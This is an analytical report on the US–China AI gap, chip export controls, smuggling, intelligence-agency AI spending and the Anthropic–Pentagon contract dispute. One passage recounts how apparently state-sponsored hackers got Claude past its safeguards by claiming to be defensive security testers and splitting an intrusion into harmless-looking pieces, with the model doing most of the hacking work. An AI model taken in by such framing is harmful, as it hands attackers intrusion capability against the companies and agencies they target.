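Unreleased models make the true lead harder to know. The opening post of the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months, ignoring Anthropic's Mythos. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, two months before it told the public, while Moonshot probably released its Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at about six months. That figure is one person's guess, but the reasoning is sound. Unreleased models matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company can use its best model to build the next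 one without ever selling it. If American companies hold back more of their strongest models, the gap between released models could close while the real one widens. Chinese companies could hold models back too, although their habit of publishing makes a large hidden stock less likely.

### What keeps the lead open

The largest American advantage is compute. The United Nations figures on supercomputers put it at about five to one, and Epoch's estimates for individual models show the same imbalance.

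| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek (China) | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 144.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

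Epoch calls the figures for the first three models speculative. Even so, xAI seems to have used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for a model that scored only two points lower. Compute helps, but a country with much less of it can stay within a year of the frontier. The shortage may hurt Chinese companies more after training, when they need chips to serve customers, run experiments and set thousands of AI agents to work on research.

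Chinese factories cannot easily make up the difference. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Huawei's chips still perform well below Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip.

Higher spending reinforces the American advantage in chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese developers could not match that even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

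Talent is the weakest of the American advantages. In Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, the United States leads in the number of models, 50 to 30, but China leads in research publications, with 41% of the top papers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have each been the most discussed Chinese AI company at some point. A lead over a country with that many competent teams is harder to keep than one that depends on a few exceptional people.

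### How knowledge reaches the followers

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from the leading developer to followers, and much of it is legal. Researchers publish methods, change jobs and try each other's products. Followers also learn which approaches work, so they can skip the ones that failed. Open weights spread more knowledge, because a company that downloads a model can study it, retrain it and build on it. Meta's Llama models were once the leading example. By early 2026, according to Chan, more of the new models uploaded to Hugging Face were based on Chinese models than on American ones. Through open weights, Chinese companies now help one another and everyone else more than American companies do.

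Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lagging developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, perhaps through thousands of accounts, and trains its own model to imitate the answers, including any reasoning the stronger model shows. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns.

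American companies have an interest in explaining Chinese success as copying, and outsiders cannot see the account records behind the accusations. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese models' performance, since Chinese companies publish detailed descriptions of real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. The Decoder noted that Kimi K3's uneven results do fit the accusation. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a company copying their models would learn much less about hacking than about building websites. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

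Distillation can help a follower get close to the leader, but it cannot easily put the follower ahead. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their Chinese rivals would soon have nothing new to copy. Stealing a model's weights would be a much bigger shortcut than distilling it.

### The chip controls, from 2022 to the H200 decision

Export controls are the main American tool for keeping the lead. From October 2022, companies needed a federal licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and the government refused applications by default. The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023. In January 2025 it added a "diffusion rule" on sales to the rest of the world, which the Trump administration repealed that May.

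In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Officials would judge applications case by case. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the terms: sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, buyers had to pass checks against military use, and the government would take 25% of the price. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

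China had received no chips by 26 February 2026, because American security reviews and Chinese import rules were both unfinished. Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a December commentary that argues for tighter rules, reports that American officials had nevertheless approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as tied to the Chinese military. These approvals only permit sales, so Nvidia may have delivered far fewer chips.

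The February Brookings commentary defended the relaxed policy on the ground that AI progress had stalled, a premise that was already out of date. It said that scaling, or improving models by adding data and compute, seemed to have "hit a wall". It argued that if superintelligence was distant, a few years' head start in chips would not be decisive, and the controls would mostly cost American companies their sales. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. Developers had found another use for compute, in reinforcement learning and in models that reason at length before they answer. Two months after the commentary appeared, Anthropic disclosed Mythos, and METR's November estimate pointed to further acceleration. There may still be a commercial case for selling the chips,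 but it can no longer rest on the claim that progress has stalled.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Chinese companies can also get American compute without a licence for China. According to the December commentary, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s through 2025. That is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a national total equivalent to around two million H100s. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved 900,000 chips would provide more computing power than the smuggled ones if they were mostly H200s and all arrived. Epoch's estimate has a wide margin of error because nobody has a count of smuggled goods and the figure has to be inferred.

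Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them, because a Chinese company could legally use a chip in a Malaysian data centre that it could not import. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI compute. This estimate and Epoch's estimate for smuggling probably do not count separate chips against the same total, but if they did, smuggling and renting would together account for more than half of China's AI compute.

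In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule that it said would stop companies from renting remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on, but qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt.

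The rule regulates the delivery of chips rather than their rental. It relies on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, who can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license rentals directly, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

The best-known smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. The Information reported that the company had facilitated at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments. It is still only alleged that those chips reached China and that Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. The December commentary opens by stating as fact that Chinese companies and the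 Chinese military have $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, but its later account of the investigation leaves open where Megaspeed's chips went. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy.

There is good evidence that large numbers of restricted chips reached China and that renting them abroad was routine. Investigators have not publicly shown that Megaspeed was responsible or that Nvidia knew.

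### Different races, by choice or by necessity

Some specialists think frontier models are the wrong measure of who is ahead. Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he agrees with Graylin that Beijing is not aiming for human-level AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* takes a similar view and describes Chinese leaders as open to sharing what they learn.

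The efficiency work is technically impressive. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network run for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion at a time, so training it takes about a tenth of the compute of a conventional model that size. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses, compares each token with only the most relevant earlier ones. Quantization stores weights as shorter, less precise numbers, which can halve the memory a model needs.

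The Chinese government supports AI adoption and robotics. Its "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, schools and hospitals, and its latest five-year plan names "embodied AI", meaning robots and self-driving vehicles, as a target industry. China is also building its own supply of chips. According to the February Brookings commentary, Zhipu developed its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

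Chan says that both necessity and policy drive this approach. The response to the H200 offer helps to separate the two. Beijing's limits on imports support Graylin's view that the government puts independence first. Chinese companies, however, seemed to want more compute. They obtained licences, rented foreign data centres and, if Epoch is right about smuggling, bought large numbers of smuggled chips. Moonshot also made Kimi K3 larger than any recent flagship model from its domestic rivals, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It seems that the state mostly chose this approach, while the frontier companies mostly had it imposed on them. If chips became plentiful in China, or Beijing changed its mind about superintelligence, these companies could probably switch to the American approach quite quickly.

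### How much room the lead gives for a pause

The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants would allow a halt of several months. With a lead of four to nine months, the United States could probably halt briefly by itself, but a year-long halt would require China to stop too. The United States would keep its advantage in chips during a halt, and Chinese companies would have less to distil, but they would still have their own research and everything the Americans had already published.

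The size of the lead also affects what each side would want from an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a seven-month American lead and asks what conditions should end a limit on training compute. Finke argues that a country with a larger lead can hold out for conditions that depend on the real danger, even if they are hard to verify and no earlier treaty has used them. A country with a small lead would presumably care more about conditions that both sides can check.

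If the American lead is small, a pause requires China's consent, but that consent may also be easier to get. A freeze on frontier development preserves whatever gap exists when it begins, so Beijing would lose less by accepting one when China is four months behind than when it is two years behind. But Beijing would have difficulty judging the gap, because it can only measure the models that American companies have released.

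## What the public record shows of intelligence spending on AI

Nobody outside the government knows how much American intelligence agencies spend on AI. The law requires officials to publish a total intelligence budget each year, but that total does not show AI spending separately. More specific figures come from anonymous officials or from contract records that cover only part of the spending. These figures still give a rough idea of scale, and they help show whether the agencies are building their own frontier models or paying to use companies' models, which matters for any pause.

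### How to read a secret budget

Until the 1990s the American government kept even its total intelligence budget secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* describes how that changed. In 1994 a House committee disclosed the figures by mistake. The federation later sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government responded by releasing the 1997 total of $26.6 billion. Regular publication began in 2007, after the September 11 commission recommended it and Congress made it law. Within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year on September 30, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, must now publish the amount Congress appropriated for national intelligence.

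These totals are the most reliable evidence available, because the law requires officials to publish them and Congress knows the true figure. But they come without any breakdown, so they show less about AI spending than the other evidence does.

Budget requests and bills rank next. They are authentic, but a request only shows what the president wants, and an authorisation act only permits spending, which Congress must also fund through an appropriation. Agencies have sometimes released their detailed budget books with the secret parts blacked out, but the newest on the federation's list are for 2016, long before anyone was buying large language models.

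A contract record is good evidence that a deal exists but weaker evidence of how much was spent, because the stated value is often a ceiling the government may never reach. A procurement notice is weaker still, since it shows only that an office wanted to buy something. Public databases also omit classified contracts, so they are least complete for intelligence agencies.

Some leaks are more reliable than others. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of a top-secret summary of that year's intelligence budget, which was as reliable as an official release. An anonymous official's description of a budget is much less reliable, because readers cannot check the wording and the official may be trying to win an argument about funding. The most specific figures on AI in American intelligence come from such descriptions.

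### Two totals and no line for AI

The United States divides its intelligence spending into two programs. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and for the strategic work of other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. The figures up to 2025 come from ODNI's table, *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

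| Fiscal year | National Intelligence Program | Military Intelligence Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion appropriated | $27.9 billion appropriated |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion appropriated | $29.8 billion appropriated |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion appropriated | $27.8 billion appropriated |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion requested | $30.9 billion appropriated |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion requested | $50.0 billion requested |

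ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the 2027 request for the national program and rules out disclosing anything further except unclassified items. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports the latest military figure, published on 30 October, and includes a similar refusal to give details.

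These totals don't show the trend in AI spending. Appropriations for the national program fell by 4% between 2024 and 2025, just as the agencies were becoming more interested in AI. The total routinely moves by several billion dollars for reasons that outsiders never learn. In 2024, for example, Congress gave the national program $4.1 billion more than the administration requested. A new AI program costing $3 billion or $4 billion a year would not stand out.

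The most striking change is in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The request is $19 billion, or 62%, above the 2026 appropriation. The department says only that the request matches the secretary's strategic priorities. The increase could be for AI, but it could just as easily be for satellites, drones or the consequences of the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

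Full declassification might not help much either, because the Pentagon does not buy AI from a single account. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commanders buy most of their software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs. A separate appropriation for software is still a limited pilot. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from the dedicated funding the article calls for. This is a reason to discount the article's complaint about underfunding, but little reason to doubt its description of the accounts.

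The Pentagon's procurement request for 2027 includes a public $4.2 billion budget line that names AI, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The budget document does not break down the amount or identify the agency that would spend it, so it is impossible to tell how much, if any, is for intelligence.

### The $9 billion request for chips

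In May 2026, the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. This is the largest sum publicly tied to AI in the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money. To get some computing capacity sooner, the administration was also "reprogramming" $800 million, which means moving money Congress had already granted for other purposes.

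The agencies needed suitable data centres as much as they needed chips. Their classified networks never connect to the public internet and run in data centres that are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security. Most of their classified AI models run on a cloud that Amazon Web Services operates for the government. In earlier years the agencies had not set aside enough money to prepare these sites for the newest hardware, partly because the latest models need far more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two before. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which the agencies most wanted, requires a very large electricity supply and special liquid cooling. A company cannot simply convert an ordinary data centre for secret work, so the agencies would have had to wait even with immediate funding.

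As a result, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, because those versions needed the superchip. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, which helps explain why the White House let the NSA keep using it during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The agencies could have worked on unclassified networks instead, but they would have risked exposing secrets.

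The $9 billion request was probably real and about the size reported, but it does not show what was spent. The White House declined to discuss the chip shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", without saying which claims were wrong. The officials who talked may have wanted to pressure Congress with a story about spies falling behind for lack of chips. However, their technical explanation is detailed and makes sense, and companies have been acting as if the demand were real. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos agreed in July 2026 to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work.

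### Has Congress approved it?

No public document shows that Congress has approved the $9 billion. The money could be part of the emergency spending request that the White House sent to Congress on 24 June 2026, about a month after the newspaper story. Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress with $67B for defense* (2026) reports that the request included $12.1 billion for classified programmes and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what either sum would buy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists the $12.1 billion only as "Other Classified Programs".

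A $9 billion chip purchase would fit inside that $12.1 billion, but nothing published connects any money in the request to the chips. The request as a whole did go well beyond the war with Iran. According to *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the president's budget director put the cost of the war at about $30 billion, less than half of the $67.1 billion for defence. The request itself, in the White House's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026), also has smaller classified items elsewhere, such as $95.5 million for the Energy Department in support of the war "and other classified purposes".

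The chips might instead be in the 2027 budget. The national program's request did not rise, and officials published it in April, before the story appeared. The military program's request rose steeply, and the *Defense Primer* notes that military intelligence money may go towards increasing the capacity of national systems, so the military program could legitimately pay for the NSA's chips. The $9 billion could therefore be in any of several places, and the public totals do not show which.

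Congress was slow with both bills. *Hegseth, Caine testify in support of supplemental budget request* (Olay, 2026) describes the defence secretary and the country's top general still arguing for the emergency money before a Senate committee on 21 July. The Senate's 2027 defence spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November, according to the date on its text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Even if both bills pass, the public might not learn whether Congress approved the purchase, because Congress sets secret amounts in classified annexes. The annual total would not show it either, because that total includes emergency funding. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) confirms this for the 2025 figure.

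### How large $9 billion is

The request is large by the standards of the intelligence agencies and small by the standards of the AI industry.

| Compared with | Amount | $9 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program request for 2026 | $81.9 billion | 11% |
| Military Intelligence Program appropriation for 2026 | $30.9 billion | 29% |
| Amazon's upgrade of its government cloud | $50 billion | 18% |
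| Nvidia's revenue for one quarter, reported in November 2026 | $115.8 billion | 8%, or about a week's revenue |
| AI spending for 2026 announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 1.4%, or about five days' spending |

The first two shares assume that the agencies would spend the whole sum in one year, but the officials did not give a period. Spread over three years, the $9 billion would be less than 4% of the national program's request each year and even harder to spot in the totals. The $800 million that the administration moved at once is about 1% of the same annual request.

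Nvidia earns about $8.9 billion in a week, so the American intelligence agencies would be a fairly ordinary customer even after their largest known AI purchase. During the Cold War, by contrast, governments often paid for the most advanced computers and industry followed. The comparison with Nvidia also suggests that money alone would not quickly solve a chip shortage for the agencies, because companies with far larger budgets want the same chips.

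### What the NSA spends on testing models

Some of the US government's testing of new AI models now falls to the NSA. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the NSA's director, the Treasury secretary and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) quotes this wording and raises reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had been told to stop publishing its own results. CAISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July, so any such instruction cannot have applied to all its work. Still, the public will learn less about the results and cost of testing as more of it moves to the NSA.

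In September 2026 a press account put the NSA's spending on model testing in the billions of dollars. The published budgets give no separate figure for the NSA, let alone for testing, so they cannot be used to check this. The sum would be surprisingly large, since even $2 billion is two and a half times the $800 million that the administration had managed to find in May for urgent computing capacity. Testing can be expensive because evaluators may have to run many copies of a model on long hacking tasks, but a figure in the billions is easier to believe if it includes the chips and data centres used for the tests. In that case it may overlap with the $9 billion, which officials wanted partly because the agencies were falling behind in testing, and adding the two together could count the same hardware twice.

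### AI in the intelligence bill for 2027

Congress sets out what the agencies may and must do in an annual authorisation act. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its version for 2027 to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves nearly all the amounts to a classified schedule, which the president may not publish except in narrow circumstances. Its opening titles give two public sums, neither for AI: $568 million for the account that funds the director's office and $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund.

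The bill has a title on AI with eleven sections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarises them but gives no cost for any. Four would clearly need staff and computing power. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to share threat information with frontier developers, and it would provide a test-bed where outside researchers could study the security of AI models, including unreleased ones. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, would study how the agencies' use of AI might lead to accidental escalation, and what could go wrong when hostile AI systems interact with American ones.

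Most of the other sections set rules or require reports. The director would have to review how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal attacks, require labels on AI output that informs such decisions, and set policy for AI agents. Congress would hear about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. The NSA would examine whether the government's procedure for handling newly discovered software flaws works for flaws in AI. Another section would ban models that have generated sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless the agency adds safeguards or the supplier fixes the problem. The director would also have to give the president and Congress an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. That provision would cost almost nothing, but it could be the most consequential one for chip exports.

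Nearly all of the public provisions are written on the assumption that companies build the models and agencies use them. None of the eleven summaries mentions an agency training a frontier model. The classified annex could include a secret programme, but these would be odd public priorities for a committee that was also funding one.

A section of the bill outside its AI title would require the government to use secure systems for the national program's budget work, including committing money, paying it out and preparing documents for Congress. This is a reasonable protection against foreign spies, who can learn a lot from invoices, but it would also remove some of the traces that journalists and researchers use to work out what the agencies buy.

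### What federal contracts show

Contracts also offer a partial view of spending. For the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for descriptions that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had legally committed itself to pay $7.2 billion under these contracts, and their potential value was $91.8 billion.

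The larger figure is much more likely to end up in a headline, but the government had committed less than 8% of that potential total. Most of the rest is in contracts that set terms in advance and price each order separately, so an agency can spend far less than the ceiling. The obligated sum averages a little under $3 billion a year.

The Defense Department held 98.9% of the potential value, or $90.7 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services was second with $138 million. Since the NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, the department's total may include some of their open contracts, but the study does not list them separately.

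These figures are an imperfect measure of AI spending. A keyword search misses a contract for chips or cloud services if the description does not mention AI, and it includes contracts in which AI is a minor feature. The study's growth rates are less reliable than its totals. It reports that obligations rose more than tenfold from its 2024 edition, but the periods differ in length, and it counts 657 Defense Department contracts for 2024 in a round that added only 489 from the whole government. Some of the earlier totals therefore seem to include older contracts. Spending almost certainly rose steeply, but the size of the increase is unclear. Brookings discloses that Amazon, which runs much of the agencies' classified cloud, is one of its donors.

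Despite these flaws, the study is useful for comparison. The secret request for $9 billion is larger than everything the federal government had committed over two and a half years under contracts openly described as AI. This suggests that the public contract record misses a large part of the government's AI spending, and perhaps most of it.

### Building models or buying access

Almost all the public evidence suggests that the agencies are paying for access to privately built models. The officials who described the $9 billion wanted to run the latest versions of ChatGPT and other commercial systems on classified networks. At the time, the NSA was finishing a classified contract with Anthropic and hoped for a similar one with OpenAI. For less secret work, the government buys access much as any large company would. Defense One (2026) reported in August that federal customers could use OpenAI's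 GPT-5.6 models through an approved enterprise service a month after their public release. The classified data centres also belong to private companies, or at least depend on them.

The same chips could be used to train models, though, and $9 billion would buy a lot of them. An agency could also take a company's finished model and train it further on intercepted messages or satellite images, which would make it better at spying without advancing the frontier. To build a frontier model from scratch, an agency would also need several hundred of the world's best AI researchers, and someone would probably notice them leaving companies that pay them extremely well. The $4.2 billion for the military's "own AI infrastructure" is the item most easily read as money for training, but the phrase describes infrastructure for running models just as well.

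If this is right, a halt at the leading American companies would also stop the supply of better models to American intelligence agencies. The agencies could keep finding new uses for the models they already had. But because they have no rival product of their own to fall back on, they would have a strong reason to oppose a halt or ask for an exemption.

The budget figures cannot rule out a secret government programme. In recent years, the national intelligence budget has changed by $3 billion to $6 billion from year to year without explanation, which is enough to hide a substantial training effort. A foreign government that had agreed to a joint pause would want evidence from the data centres rather than American budget totals.

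### Other countries

For other countries the record is much thinner, and none of them offers a public figure that could be set beside the $9 billion.

Israel's armed forces have put more effort into building their own tools. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* contrasts the American purchase with Israeli systems such as Lohem, which managed the planning of recent strikes without depending entirely on outside civilian clouds. The article gives no cost for the Israeli systems. They sort battlefield data and help plan operations, which an army can develop tools to do without training anything close to a frontier model. The Israeli example therefore doesn't show that a small state can do without the large AI companies.

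Britain publishes the combined spending of its three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, but does not list AI spending separately. Russia keeps much of its security spending secret, and there is no public figure for what its intelligence services spend on AI.

China matters most for a pause, but there is no public figure for its intelligence spending on AI either. Neither the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, nor Chinese military intelligence publishes a budget. Procurement records are the best source, because Chinese military units and public bodies advertise many of their purchases. These records can show that a particular office wanted translation software or a system for analysing satellite images. They cannot be added up into a budget, because the most sensitive purchases need not be advertised and a notice does not prove that anyone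 delivered the goods. Defence Blog writes that the Chinese military has brought AI into intelligence analysis, drone operations and electronic warfare at a pace that worries American officials, but it gives no spending figure.

Graylin's estimate that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI covers the whole country, and there is no sound way to work out the intelligence services' share. American officials may have better information from their own spies, but public sources don't show whether Chinese intelligence spends more or less on AI than American intelligence does.

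## What intelligence agencies do in the competition

Outsiders know more about what American intelligence agencies do with AI than about how much they spend on it. The agencies use companies' models, test them, help protect them, and spy on foreign developers. Most of this work gives the agencies reasons to want stronger models, although in one reported case they asked for restraint. Since October 2026, the official who oversees all the agencies has also led the government's AI task force.

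### Sifting intercepts and breaking into networks

An intelligence agency can use a language model to score each intercepted message for how likely it is to matter to an analyst. Suppose an agency intercepts ten million messages, of which 100 matter, and its model catches 99 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would get about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged message in a thousand would be worth reading. If a better model wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the rest, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and about one flagged message in eleven would be worth reading. Small gains in accuracy therefore matter a lot to these agencies.

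The Philadelphia Inquirer describes AI as particularly valuable for finding intercepts that analysts have overlooked. In September the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). CIA Director John Ratcliffe set out plans to speed up the agency's adoption of AI in his first major public speech, on 1 July (Washington Examiner, *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA*, 2026). He spoke at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which runs most of the agencies' classified AI. These accounts all come from officials promoting their own plans, and the officials have published no figures on what the models found or missed.

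The best public account of a state using AI for hacking comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and gave it the work in small, harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded and the model sometimes made up passwords. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Chinese hackers also benefit from better American models, at least until the developer notices and closes their accounts.

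### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

An agency that buys a model from a company also has to accept the company's terms or get them changed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use the model, within the law. The early dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

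| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products out within 180 days |
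| Summer | A federal judge in California finds that the Pentagon acted illegally in a parallel designation |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

The two courts judged designations under different rules, so both rulings can stand. The Californian judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges in Washington applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

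The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it got different terms. In May, officials told the New York Times that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had authorised the agency to keep using Mythos, and that a classified contract was nearly final. The contract left out "any lawful use" and excluded Americans' data. The officials said the White House wanted it to be a model for other companies. The same month, several large technology companies accepted the Pentagon's wording.

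The NSA gave up little in this concession. The law already bars it and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and tightly restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad, so Anthropic's limit mostly repeated existing ones. The Pentagon's dispute also covered weapons, which the law restricts much less. The reported contract still matters for a pause because it suggests that an agency will accept a developer's restrictions when it badly wants the product and the restrictions hardly affect its work, whereas a halt to better models would affect that work considerably.

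### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, three months into the dispute, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. In it he ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy from several suppliers. He also told them to make sure no company could disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

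Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year from the order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly break this policy. The permitted reasons include operational needs and testing. The NSA's arrangement with Anthropic might qualify for such a waiver.

Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as an attempt to manage dependence on a technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thinks it settles who controls a model in service but not who decides what counts as lawful use, and he wants Congress to decide that. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this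 administration to apply the safeguards. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

Halting the training of new models would not break the rule against disabling systems, because the agencies would keep the systems they already had. But if an agreement required companies to withdraw or weaken models already in use, an American company could not do so for its national security customers without the government's consent.

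### Testing models before release

The memorandum gave the NSA's director, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, and it called for a dedicated test range. These provisions cover systems that the government uses. *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security* (2026), a news summary from the next day, says Trump also required developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for testing before public release. The memorandum has no such clause. The claim may refer instead to the executive order of 2 June that set up the NSA's classified benchmarking. In May, Trump had called off signing an order that would have formalised the sharing of unreleased models, saying he "didn't like aspects of it".

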